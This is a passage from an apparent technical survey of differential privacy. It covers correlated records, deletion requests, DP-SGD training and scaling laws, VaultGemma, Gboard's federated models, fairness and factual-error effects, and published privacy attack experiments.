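| 1 | 89% | 46% | 82% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 72% | 95% | 68% |

The "20% error" columns allow for certain probabilities in the fitted model being up to 20% too high or too low. This allowance reduces accuracy only slightly at ε = 1 or more, but it roughly halves the success rate of both methods at ε = 0.5. The test measured accuracy under an assumed chain without checking whether people's movements follow such a chain, and weekly routines give some reason to doubt that they do.

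### Several streams and several attributes

A person's records may depend on other people's as well as on their own past. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models several data streams that influence one another, such as readings from neighbouring sensors. The method adds noise to older data before publishing it. An old reading reveals less about someone's current state because the influence of the past fades over time.

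They build on an earlier formula for a single stream. Let Δ be the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, that changing the old state can make to the probabilities for the current state. If the release has a guarantee of ε for the old data, its guarantee for the current state is ln(1 + Δ(e^ε − 1)). At ε = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 0.16. The old data still has the original guarantee of ε = 1, so delaying a release helps hide where someone is now but doesn't help hide that they visited a clinic last month.

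Luo and colleagues report that, in tests with two streams, their method improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy by about 50% over existing methods for correlated data. They also found that stronger links between streams can reduce the worst-case leakage, because the effect of a change spreads across them. They repeat the mistaken claim that differential privacy assumes independent records, but their own guarantee does assume that the data holder knows how the streams influence one another and how quickly that influence fades.

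In the local model, the dependence is often among one person's own answers. A survey app may add noise to each answer separately, but the noisy answer to one question can still reveal the answer to another. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) measured this leakage in four real datasets with five common local methods. The worst cases were relatively rare. One answer could also reveal more about a second than the second revealed about the first.

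In one example, a disease affects 10% of people, and a medicine is taken by 1% of those who have it and by nobody else. The app reports both facts by randomised response at ε = 1. The noisy answer about the medicine reveals almost nothing about the disease, with a leakage of 0.02. But the noisy answer about the disease has a leakage of 0.94 about the medicine, close to the maximum of 1, because anyone who takes the medicine has the disease. The two answers together can leak up to 1.94 about the medicine.

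The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two facts is only about 0.09, so someone relying on it would probably ignore the connection. Jayawardana and colleagues found that standard correlation measures do not reliably predict leakage, and proved that leakage can reach its maximum even when the correlation is weak. Their algorithms calculate leakage from the joint probabilities of the two answers.

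Those probabilities may be out of date or come from a different population. In *Dependency Triad* (2026), Jayawardana and colleagues consider a survey that starts in five US states and uses the results to set the noise for the others. The time needed to find the worst leakage over all plausible probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. They therefore summarise the relationship between two questions in three numbers and use a simple formula to calculate an upper limit on the leakage from them. The limit is safe only if the true probabilities lie within the range the survey designers allowed for.

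When people choose their own level of privacy, their choices can also be correlated with their data. In *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) give the example of people with very high or low body weights asking for more protection than others. The usual definition for this setting compares datasets in which a person's weight changes but their requested ε stays the same. If the output reveals the requested ε, it may also reveal the weight. Chaudhuri and Courtade instead compare datasets that include both the person's weight and their request with datasets that include neither. Some of their algorithms provide this protection without knowing how the two are related.

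### Deletion requests when records are related

Related records also complicate the right to have one's data deleted. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, ask which other records a company must withhold so that nobody can infer the deleted one. In their model, a sequence of yes-or-no records follows a publicly known Markov chain, and the company publishes each record exactly or leaves it blank.

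In one example, a record that is 0 has a 1% chance of changing to 1 at each step, and a record that is 1 has an 80% chance of changing back. Suppose that 1 means being at a clinic during a given hour, and that a patient asks a company to delete one hour. If the next record is a 1, the odds that the patient was at the clinic during the deleted hour rise by a factor of 20. For a 1 two hours after the deleted hour, the factor is about 4, and for a 1 three hours after, it is about 1.6. If the company wants to limit the change in odds to a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, it can publish everything from the third record after the deleted hour onwards.

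The first two records need more care. The company must always withhold a 1, but if it published every 0, a blank would reveal a 1, so it must withhold many of the 0s too. One scheme that stays within the limit always withholds the first record and publishes about one in six of the 0s in the second.

Here too, the result depends on knowing the chain. If patients had only a 50% chance of leaving the clinic each hour, the third record could change the odds by a factor of nearly 8, and the company would have published it without restriction. Massny and colleagues' analysis also covers only records with two possible values.

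Deleting one person's data can even expose other people's data. A company that deletes someone's data from a trained model usually aims to produce the model it would have obtained by training without that person. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains why this does not ensure privacy. If a company publishes an exact total before and after deleting Alice's data, the difference reveals it. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a few accounts can request their deletion and use the changing results to reconstruct almost all of the remaining data.

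*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) adds that some of these tasks are possible under differential privacy if nobody requests a deletion. Deletions are a problem because perfect retraining specifies the new output but doesn't limit what the sequence of outputs reveals. The paper therefore proposes a limit on this leakage, in addition to the requirement that the results reflect the remaining data.

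People's deletion requests may also be related. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a guild whose members vote on whether to all ask a company to delete their work. It also describes Bob, who checks a model, finds that it does not reproduce his personal information, and decides not to request deletion. After the company processes other people's requests, the new model does reproduce his information.

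## Experiments on training models with differential privacy

Theorems on accuracy mostly describe worst cases, so researchers have to train private models to find out how much accuracy is lost on real text and images. Nearly all of these experiments use DP-SGD, which makes two changes to the usual way of training a neural network.

### One step of DP-SGD

In each of the thousands of steps of ordinary training, the trainer picks a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which lists how a small increase in each of the model's parameters would change the error on that example. The trainer then averages the gradients and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. DP-SGD also caps the length of each example's gradient before adding them up, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

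Suppose a model has two parameters, the batch has four examples and the cap C is 1. Any gradient longer than 1 shrinks to a length of 1 and keeps its direction.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 4 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The capped gradients add up to (1.5, 0.2). Removing one example would change this sum by a vector of length at most 1, so the sensitivity equals the cap. For each parameter, the trainer draws noise with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the cap. With σ = 1, the draws might be −0.7 and 1.1, which makes the sum (0.8, 1.3) and the average (0.2, 0.325). If the trainer subtracts a tenth of the average from the parameters, the first falls by 0.02 and the second by 0.0325. Without noise, the average would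 have been (0.375, 0.05), and the parameters would have fallen by 0.0375 and 0.005.

With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the capped gradients would add up to (1,500, 200). The same noise would give an average of (0.3748, 0.0503), which is almost exactly right. The amount of noise depends on the cap, not the number of examples, so dividing by a larger batch makes it smaller. The *noise-batch ratio*, which is σ divided by the batch size, is 0.25 for four examples and 0.00025 for 4,000.

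A larger batch also uses each example more often, which increases the privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD in its present form and a method for tracking this loss. The method takes into account that an attacker does not know which batches contained a given example. It also tracks the distribution of the privacy loss across steps, instead of adding up a worst-case ε for each step. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and batches of 1% of the data, it gives a proven bound of ε = 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, compared with a weaker bound of 9.34 from an advanced composition theorem.

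For fairly large batches, Abadi and colleagues proved that a σ proportional to q√T/ε is enough, where T is the number of steps and q is the share of the data in each batch. Dividing σ by the batch size gives a noise-batch ratio proportional to √T/(εN), where N is the number of examples in the dataset. This ratio doesn't depend on the batch size, so beyond a certain point larger batches no longer help. With small batches, however, reducing σ much further would make ε rise steeply. The trainer therefore has to keep σ nearly constant, so doubling the batch almost halves the ratio.

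In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits and 73% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at ε = 8. By 2022, Soham De and colleagues had reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that their accuracy at ε = 1 was only 56.4%, compared with more than 95% for the same kind of network without privacy.

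### Smaller models and much larger batches

Language models need far more computing than image classifiers, and developers have to decide how to divide it between model size, batch size and number of steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how this choice affects private training. They trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, which learn to fill in hidden words in a text. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from about 0.016 to 0.0000001, and trained for up to 128,000 steps.

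These runs all used batches of 1,024 text sequences. To predict results for other batch sizes, McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size affects a model's error mainly through the noise-batch ratio. They could then calculate the ratio for any combination of ε, batch size and amount of data, and look up the error measured at that ratio. Their calculations assume that each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

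Private training works best with much smaller models. With data from 100 million people and 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, whereas ordinary scaling laws give about 10 billion. The usual advice without privacy is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

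This is partly because every parameter receives its own noise. In a model with d parameters, the noise vector is about σC√d long. For a billion parameters and σ = 0.6, that is about 19,000 times the cap, C. With a batch of 1,024 examples, the noise would be more than 18 times as long as the longest possible average gradient, but with a batch of 518,000 it would be only about 4% as long. A smaller model receives less noise and also needs less computation per example, so the trainer can use larger batches.

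The ordinary recipe for private training can waste most of the computing. McKenna and colleagues compared three fixed recipes, each using 10^19 operations, for data from 10 million people. The one closest to ordinary practice, with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, performed very poorly at most values of ε. A recipe chosen with the new scaling laws matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computing.

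Extra computing also eventually stops helping much. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond about 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters brings little improvement. Further gains require data from more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with a billion parameters could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 operations.

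Choosing the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, adds to the work of training. Developers often tune it on a small model and transfer it to a large one, but Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the standard rule for this fails under differential privacy. As a layer gets wider, the noise grows but the capped gradient does not, so the useful part of each update shrinks. They adjust the noise and the caps in the small model until its signal-to-noise ratio matches that of the large one. In tests on several kinds of network, the largest based on OpenAI's GPT-2, this worked at least as well as tuning each model separately.

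### VaultGemma

Google used the scaling laws to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained the model on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, the same mixture it had used for Gemma 2.

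Google divided the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Short sequences need less computation, which left more for large batches. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. That amounts to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data, and about 53,000 tokens per parameter, which is well within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. The final error was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

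VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, with one sequence as the unit of privacy. A long document takes up several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. If a short text appeared in seven sequences, group privacy would give it a weaker guarantee of ε ≤ 14, with a larger δ. In a blog post on the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that a user-level guarantee would be better for data that clearly links texts to users.

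Google also explains the guarantee informally: if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". Strictly, ε = 2 allows one sequence to make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely. This hardly matters for a long number that the model would otherwise produce once in a trillion attempts, but it could matter for a yes-or-no question about someone. Google found no memorised training text in its tests, but it checked for copied passages, not for facts.

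The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages, and the second column shows roughly what score guessing would get.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
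| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair as an average, but VaultGemma does better than GPT-2 on general knowledge and clearly worse on HellaSwag. It has fewer parameters than GPT-2, but Google trained it with far newer methods. It trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, as one would expect if the noise hides facts that appear only a few times. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

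As of late 2026, there seems to be no language model larger than VaultGemma that was trained with differential privacy from the start. More recent studies still use VaultGemma as their example of a model trained this way.

### Fine-tuning a public model

Most developers who want a private model start with one that someone else has trained on public data without differential privacy. They use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on their own sensitive data, which is cheaper than using it for all of the training. The model already represents grammar or the shapes of common objects, so it has much less to learn from the noisy gradients.

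On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the best private model trained from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. A private model first trained on four billion public web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

Developers can reduce the noise further by freezing the public model and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, Kunwar and Gupta (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron with two kinds of adapter, one of which had on average 7.6 times fewer parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The larger adapter was slightly better without privacy, at 17.5 against 18.1, but the smaller one was better at ε = 0.5, at 27.5 against 29.3. As in McKenna and colleagues'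 experiments, private training works better with fewer parameters, though here too it makes predictions considerably worse.

*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at the software company JetBrains, in which a four-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to complete code. On a measure of overlap with the correct code, the public model scored 69.3, the privately fine-tuned model 74.8 and the ordinarily fine-tuned model 75.3. Private fine-tuning achieved 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning on this measure, and 70% and 73% on two others.

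These results came with an ε of about 30, which allows a single training example to change the odds of a given outcome by a factor of up to 10 trillion. The proven guarantee is almost meaningless, so the evidence for the model's privacy comes from attack tests. The private model was also trained on only 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the ordinary one, because more training would have exceeded the privacy budget. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of having less data. JetBrains used the private model only for research.

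Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when it was pretrained on public web data and only the fine-tuning was private. Text and pictures on the web include things that people posted for a particular purpose, published by accident or never published themselves. The pretrained model may have memorised some of this material, and private fine-tuning does not remove it. A model described as private could still output someone's address if its developers did not treat the pretraining data as needing protection.

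They also argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much public data helps. Many researchers train on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, but every category in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet, so the model has little left to learn. Sensitive data may look quite different from anything on the web. Without fine-tuning, one large model trained on web images scored only 59.6% on a set of medical images, slightly better than guessing. A third concern is that the best public models are too big for a phone, so users have to send their data to a company's servers.

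Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pretraining on curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented, could be a solution. Google instead trained VaultGemma privately from the start, and its benchmark scores show how much less useful this still makes a model. Of the two approaches, only private fine-tuning currently gives good results for a developer with a modest amount of sensitive data. To describe it accurately, the developer would need to state that the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

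### User-level training and Google's keyboard

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that a guarantee for single texts is weaker for people who contribute more of them. The same problem arises with the Netflix ratings. To give a user-level guarantee, the trainer samples users instead of examples, computes one update from all of each sampled user's data, and caps the length of that update. The same cap then limits each person's influence on the model, whether they have written five messages or 5,000.

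User-level training needs a higher noise-batch ratio because N in the formula is now the number of users. If a million users have written 100 messages each, N falls from 100 million to one million, and the ratio is 100 times as high for the same ε and number of steps. Each update also takes more computation because it covers many messages. User-level training therefore suits companies with very many users and rather small models.

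Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses language models with only a few million parameters to suggest the next word or rank possible corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains these models without collecting what people type. In each round, at least 6,500 phones download the current model, train it on their own text, limit the size of the resulting change and send it back. Google's server adds the changes together, adds noise and updates the model. This is still the central model of differential privacy, because the server adds the noise. For two of the language models, Google also used a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the changes, although this made training notably slower.

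Standard DP-SGD relies on random sampling, but Google cannot choose phones at random, because a phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection. Google therefore uses another algorithm, DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of updates. Its guarantee depends on how many times one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. To space out participation, each phone has a timer that usually keeps it from taking part again for two to six days.

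Xu and colleagues tested whether the noise-batch ratio determines accuracy. They trained models with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, and again with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The ratio is about 0.0011 in both cases, and the models were about equally accurate. The second setup is far more private because 13 times as much noise hides each phone's contribution.

The unit of privacy is everything on one phone, so the guarantee is user-level for anyone with only one device. The table shows four of the models that rank possible words as people type. The last column gives the reduction in words that users had to correct or change in live tests.

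| Users of | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | ε (δ = 10^−10) | Fewer words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.6 million | 870 | 3 | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| French | 2.8 million | 1,300 | 4 | 7.3 | 1.8% |
| German | 3.2 million | 1,170 | 5 | 9.0 | 1.0% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 430 | 7 | 9.6 | 1.7% |

The Portuguese model had the weakest guarantee despite the shortest training, because there were so few phones that each had to take part more often. Models trained on larger populations tended to have better guarantees.

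In five European countries, private neural networks predicted the next word better than the simpler models they replaced. In Germany, for example, users chose the keyboard's suggestions 8% more often. In the United States, Brazil and India, Google already had neural networks trained without differential privacy, and the private versions performed about as well. Some of this success comes from public data. Google first trained each model on web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training. The stated guarantees also leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning.

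At ε = 9, one phone's data could change the odds by a factor of about 8,000. That is a weak guarantee by the standards of the definition, but it covers everything that someone has typed on the phone. VaultGemma's lower ε of 2 applies to a single sequence, so under group privacy a person whose writing fills five sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 10.

The privacy guarantees have since improved. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that better noise algorithms reduced ε from 9.0 to 4 for the Spanish word-ranking model and from 9.6 to 8.2 for the Portuguese one. A model for Brazil had an ε of 1.2, and an Indonesian model with an ε of 2.7 replaced one without differential privacy and performed comparably.

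In the latest test, Google processed the updates in secure hardware designed to hide data even from whoever operates the machine. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that an English model trained this way left typing speed unchanged and used a third of the previous privacy budget. That budget is measured in zCDP, a related measure that grows roughly with the square of ε, so ε fell from about 7.5 to about 4. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

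### Who loses accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some groups. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups in tasks such as recognising gender and age from photographs of faces. Examples from these groups tend to have longer gradients, so the cap shrinks them more. In the four-example step above, it removed four fifths of the third example's gradient and left the first two unchanged. Later studies found the same effect even when the groups were equally large or the privacy guarantee was loose.

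A group in 2023 suggested that careless tuning was to blame. Earlier researchers had often reused settings that suited ordinary training, such as the learning rate and batch size, for private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on six datasets at ε = 5, with models that predicted outcomes such as people's income, bar exam results or whether the police would arrest someone again. It compared men with women in three of the datasets. In the other three, it compared people with and without difficulty seeing, people with and without glasses, and a common and a rare handwritten digit.

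Private training with the reused settings lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. When Demelius and colleagues tuned the settings for private training, overall accuracy improved on all six, but the gap narrowed on only three. Tuning completely removed the gap added by private training only in the re-arrest data. Tuning is therefore worthwhile but does not reliably fix the problem, and it uses the sensitive data again, which reduces privacy somewhat unless the trainer accounts for it. A variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor, to preserve their relative sizes, did not reliably help either.

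The results also depended on the measure. In the income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the model ranked people by likely income. A developer who checks only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network theoretically and finds that a group's loss depends on how strong its distinguishing features are compared with the noise, how much the cap shrinks its gradients, and its share of the data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combines private training with several methods for making models fairer. The effect on accuracy differed between subgroups, datasets and fairness methods, even when the overall balance of privacy and accuracy looked good. A developer therefore cannot tell which groups will lose accuracy without measuring each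 one separately.

### Factual errors in private language models

Rare facts pose a problem similar to the one posed by small groups. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied whether private language models make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that editors had created after the model's original training. They then asked the model to write these articles from their titles. An automated checker split each result into single claims and compared them with the real article.

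Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning gave only 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. For science topics, the share was 52.1% before fine-tuning, 56.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 53.5% at both values of ε. Most of these differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, but the one for AI topics at ε = 16 was not.

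Ramesh and colleagues describe this as an increase in hallucinations, or false statements by language models. The privately fine-tuned models did make more false statements than ordinarily fine-tuned ones, but they were about as accurate as the original model. The noise seems mainly to have prevented them from learning new facts, and because the task required a full article, they made false claims where they lacked facts. The noise had little effect on facts that GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning.

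Five computer science students also rated claims from 30 pairs of articles on AI, written by the ordinary model and the private one at ε = 16. In the half that the automated checker had scored higher, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims and 43% of the private model's to be true. The source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students often disagreed with the automated checker about individual claims, but the private model was less accurate overall by both measures. At ε = 16, the private model often had better perplexity (the usual measure of a language model's quality) on science topics than the ordinary one, even though its articles contained more errors.

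Training privately from the start had a larger effect. The table shows the average percentage of correct claims for VaultGemma and three non-private models. The third row covers 250 articles chosen at random from older Wikipedia data.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

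Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. Still, in the science comparison, VaultGemma and GPT-2 were about equally accurate, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included these articles and GPT-2's could not have.

Noise may affect a model by making it less certain about the next word, so that it spreads probability over more alternatives, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues observed this in their fine-tuned models. The order of the most likely words also changed for new material, which would not happen if the model's choices had only become more random.

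One experiment tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it, using invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. A public GPT-2 model trained without noise learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, however often they appeared. A GPT-2 model without any previous training did even worse.

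These numbers come from a small experiment with five facts at each frequency, and they do not apply to larger training runs. VaultGemma answered 11% of the trivia questions correctly at ε = 2, so it must have learned many facts under a much stricter guarantee per sequence. It trained on billions of sequences in batches of half a million, which makes the ratio of noise to batch size far lower than a small dataset allows. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records is much closer to the small experiment, and its model could write fluently about patients' conditions without having learned the facts in their records.

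## Attack experiments on correlated and repeated data

Training experiments show how much the noise reduces accuracy. Researchers test how much information still gets through the noise by attacking the output themselves, using data for which they know the right answers. A successful attack gives a minimum estimate of the risk, because a real attacker with the same knowledge could do at least as well, but a failed attack proves little, since an attacker with a better method or more background knowledge might succeed.

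A proven ε sets an upper limit on how much can leak, but for related people or repeated text that limit is often too high to rule anything out. Experiments can then give some idea of how much leaks in practice.

### Friends' locations on Gowalla

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, combined friendships with a differentially private release to estimate where people go. Their data came from Gowalla, a social network whose members checked in at places they visited. They selected 6,969 members who had each checked in at least ten times in or around New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles. These members had 98,802 check-ins and 47,502 friendships with one another. The places two friends visited tended to be closer together than those visited by two people linked only through others.

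In the experiment, a data holder describes each member by the six places they visit most, sorts the members into eight clusters and publishes the centre of each cluster with Laplace noise. An attacker who knows where all the other members go tries to locate the remaining one. Liu and colleagues divided each city into 400 squares. Before seeing the release, the attacker has 8.38 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about 330 equally likely squares.

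The experiment compared two attackers. One ignores friendships and treats every other member as an equally good guide to the target's possible location. The other gives more weight to squares near the target's friends. Both then check which candidate locations best fit the noisy centres.

The attacker who used friendships made smaller errors and ended up less uncertain. Liu and colleagues plot this gain but do not quantify it. An attacker who knew the friendships and the locations of only 3,500 other members learned more than one who knew the locations of all 6,968 but ignored friendships. The friendship attack also exceeded the limit they had proved for an attacker who treats the records as independent. They concluded that differential privacy underestimates the risk when records are related, and that an attacker who uses those relationships can violate its guarantees.

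Liu and colleagues then repeated the attack against their own method, dependent differential privacy, which adds extra noise for related records. The attacker who used friendships now learned only about as much as the other attacker had learned from the ordinary release. At ε = 0.9, the noisy centres still sorted members into clusters with nearly 80% accuracy, more than twice the accuracy with noise based on group privacy. To set the noise, however, they assumed a formula for how likely friends are to visit nearby places. They acknowledge in their conference slides that an exact calculation requires knowing how the data arose.

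In the comments under Princeton CITP's blog post on the attack, Frank McSherry replied that a person's decision to take part causes no disclosure. If the target had withheld their check-ins, the attacker would still have known the friendships and where the friends go. The eight centres would also have been nearly the same, since each summarises about 870 members on average and the noise hides most of any one member's contribution. The attacker would therefore have drawn nearly the same conclusion about the target.

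McSherry also asked why the plotted leakage was zero at ε = 0, where the output is pure noise. Changchang Liu answered that it was zero only for the attacker who ignores friendships. The attacker who uses friendships learns something even at ε = 0, because the friendships themselves are revealing. The experiment's measure of leakage therefore includes information that did not come from the release.

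For the attacker who knows everyone else's locations, this accounts for the entire excess over the limit. Once all the other records are fixed, the release can change the odds between two possible locations for the target by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker knows about friendships. The attacker with 3,500 records might learn more than that from the release, because the centres also contain information about friends whose locations this attacker does not know. Liu and colleagues did not measure what either attacker could infer from friendships alone, so their experiment shows that friends' locations are revealing, but not how much a differentially private release adds to what an attacker could already infer.

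Prateek Mittal, one of the three researchers, defended the purpose of the work. He wrote that removing your genetic data from a database may not protect you if a close relative's data remain, and that designers often apply differential privacy to networks without checking for this. *Inference attacks against differentially private query results from genomic datasets* also addresses the concern about relatives' records.

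### Membership inference with related training records

Researchers often measure the success of membership inference by the attacker's *advantage*. This is the share of training records, or members, that the attack correctly flags minus the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved that differential privacy limits the advantage to at most

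(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

With a negligible δ, the limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and almost 1 at ε = 10. The best earlier bound was 0.63 at ε = 1.

The proof assumes that members and non-members are drawn independently from the same population. Most experiments meet this assumption by splitting a dataset at random. In practice, a hospital may train a model on its own patients, while the non-members are patients of other hospitals. Humphries and colleagues therefore describe an attacker who knows what each hospital's patients are like but not which hospital trained the model. Without the model, this attacker can only guess who is a member. With it, the attacker may be able to tell which hospital trained it, and then infer that any record typical of that hospital is likely to be a member.

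The limit no longer holds here. If all of a hospital's records were identical, the only remaining guarantee would be group privacy for the whole training set, as with Mary's relatives.

To see how much this matters, Humphries and colleagues trained small neural networks with differential privacy on six datasets, including census, hospital and school records. They mostly used an attack that flags a record as part of the training data (a member) if the model's error on it is low. They did not adapt any attack to exploit links between records. For comparison, they mixed the members and non-members, split them again at random and repeated each test.

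In the first tests, a clustering algorithm divided people into two dissimilar groups, one used for training and the other as the non-members. This artificial split was designed to show how bad the problem could get. On census data, the attack was close to perfect at ε = 1 and above.

Another set of tests varied the share of men in the training data, while half the non-members were men and half were women. When the model had trained only on women at ε = 0.01, the attack worked about as well as against a model trained on a balanced group without differential privacy. When most of the training data came from men, the attack could do worse than random guessing. The models predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's even when they had trained only on men, so the attack wrongly classified women as members.

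Humphries and colleagues also used divisions that already existed in the data:

| Members | Non-members | Effect on the attack, compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients in one of four datasets | Patients in the other three | Significantly more successful |
| Pupils at one Portuguese school | Pupils at another | More successful |
| Hospital patients in one region of Texas | Patients in other regions | Modestly more successful |
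| People in one extract from the US census | People in another extract, which other researchers had prepared | Considerably more successful |

In the last case, private training seemed to do little to prevent the attack. Each model had 10,000 training records, so even a small ε required little noise compared with what the records had in common.

These attacks appear to detect mainly which group the training data came from. In the tests on men and women, the models were about as accurate on new people from a similarly composed group as on members, especially at low ε. An attack based on the model's error would presumably flag those new people about as often as it flagged members. A patient who kept their record out of the training data would therefore gain little, just as Mary would gain little by withholding her data from the health office. Humphries and colleagues stress that differential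 privacy still holds but does not limit this kind of inference.

The distinction may matter little to the patient. If an addiction clinic trains a model and an attacker can tell that someone's record resembles those of its patients, the attacker has learned something sensitive whether or not the clinic used that record. But a developer who wants to know whether the training algorithm is at fault needs a test that separates resemblance from membership. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) defines membership privacy in a way that better suits the narrower question of whether a record was used. Under its definition, the training data come from a larger parent dataset, whose records may be related, and the attacker does not know for certain which records the developer used.

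### One user's repeated choices

A person's records can also reveal more together than any one of them does alone. Apple collects some usage data from phones and computers in the local model, where the device adds the noise. In *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) studied what an attacker could learn from many such reports by the same user. They used Apple's settings for each daily report, which were ε = 4 for emojis and ε = 8 for websites.

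Under basic composition, 180 daily emoji reports add up to ε = 720. An ε that large guarantees no meaningful privacy, but it does not show that an attack would work.

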